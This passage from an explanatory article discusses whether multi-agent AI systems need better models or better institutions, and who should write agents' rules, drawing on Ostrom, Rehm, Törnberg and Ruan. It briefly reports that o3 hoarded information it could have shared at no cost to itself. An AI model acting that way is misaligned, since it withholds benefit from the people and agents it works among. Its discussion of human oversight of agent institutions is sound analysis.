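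The strongest argument for better models comes from two of the people who argue for better institutions. Rehm cites *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026), by Huang, Truong and others, for a formal result that rules can't secure the best outcome for a group if they can't cover every situation. The paper's subtitle proposes "prosocial agents", which give some weight to others' interests, to fill the gaps.

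Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by a "better" model. A more capable model is less likely to empty a lake of fish by mistake, but greater capability didn't stop o3 from hoarding information it could have shared without any loss to itself. A model that serves its user more faithfully could make things worse, since users' interests conflict. Only a model that sometimes puts the group ahead of its user would reduce the need for institutions, and it isn't clear that many people would want to buy one. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* argues for institutional design and compares relying on one model's good character to trusting "a single supposedly benevolent king", but it accepts that institutions don't remove the need for aligned models.

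### Who should write the rules?

In Ostrom's villages, the people bound by a rule also lived with its consequences. When agents follow a rule, the consequences may fall on people elsewhere. Huang, Truong and colleagues conclude on their poster for the same paper that humans should have a say in the values built into agents' institutions as long as humans bear the consequences, even if AI systems become able to design and run those institutions themselves.

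Humans and agents could divide rule-making by level. Ostrom distinguished everyday rules, the rules for changing them, and constitutional rules about who has the power to change them. Törnberg would leave the constitutional rules to humans, who would answer to the people affected, and let agents make most daily decisions. Rehm's simulation already works somewhat like this. His agents could pass almost any law, but he had decided in advance that a majority could remove a member, and that choice shaped their politics, much of which revolved around removal.

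Giving humans the highest level leaves open which humans should hold it. Ruan worries that the companies that own the infrastructure will decide by default, and notes that Meta bought Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, in March 2026. Ruan's suggestions include founding rules that expire unless members ratify them again, and a guaranteed right to leave. But somebody still has to write the first version of those rules, and Ruan admits no proposal fully solves this.
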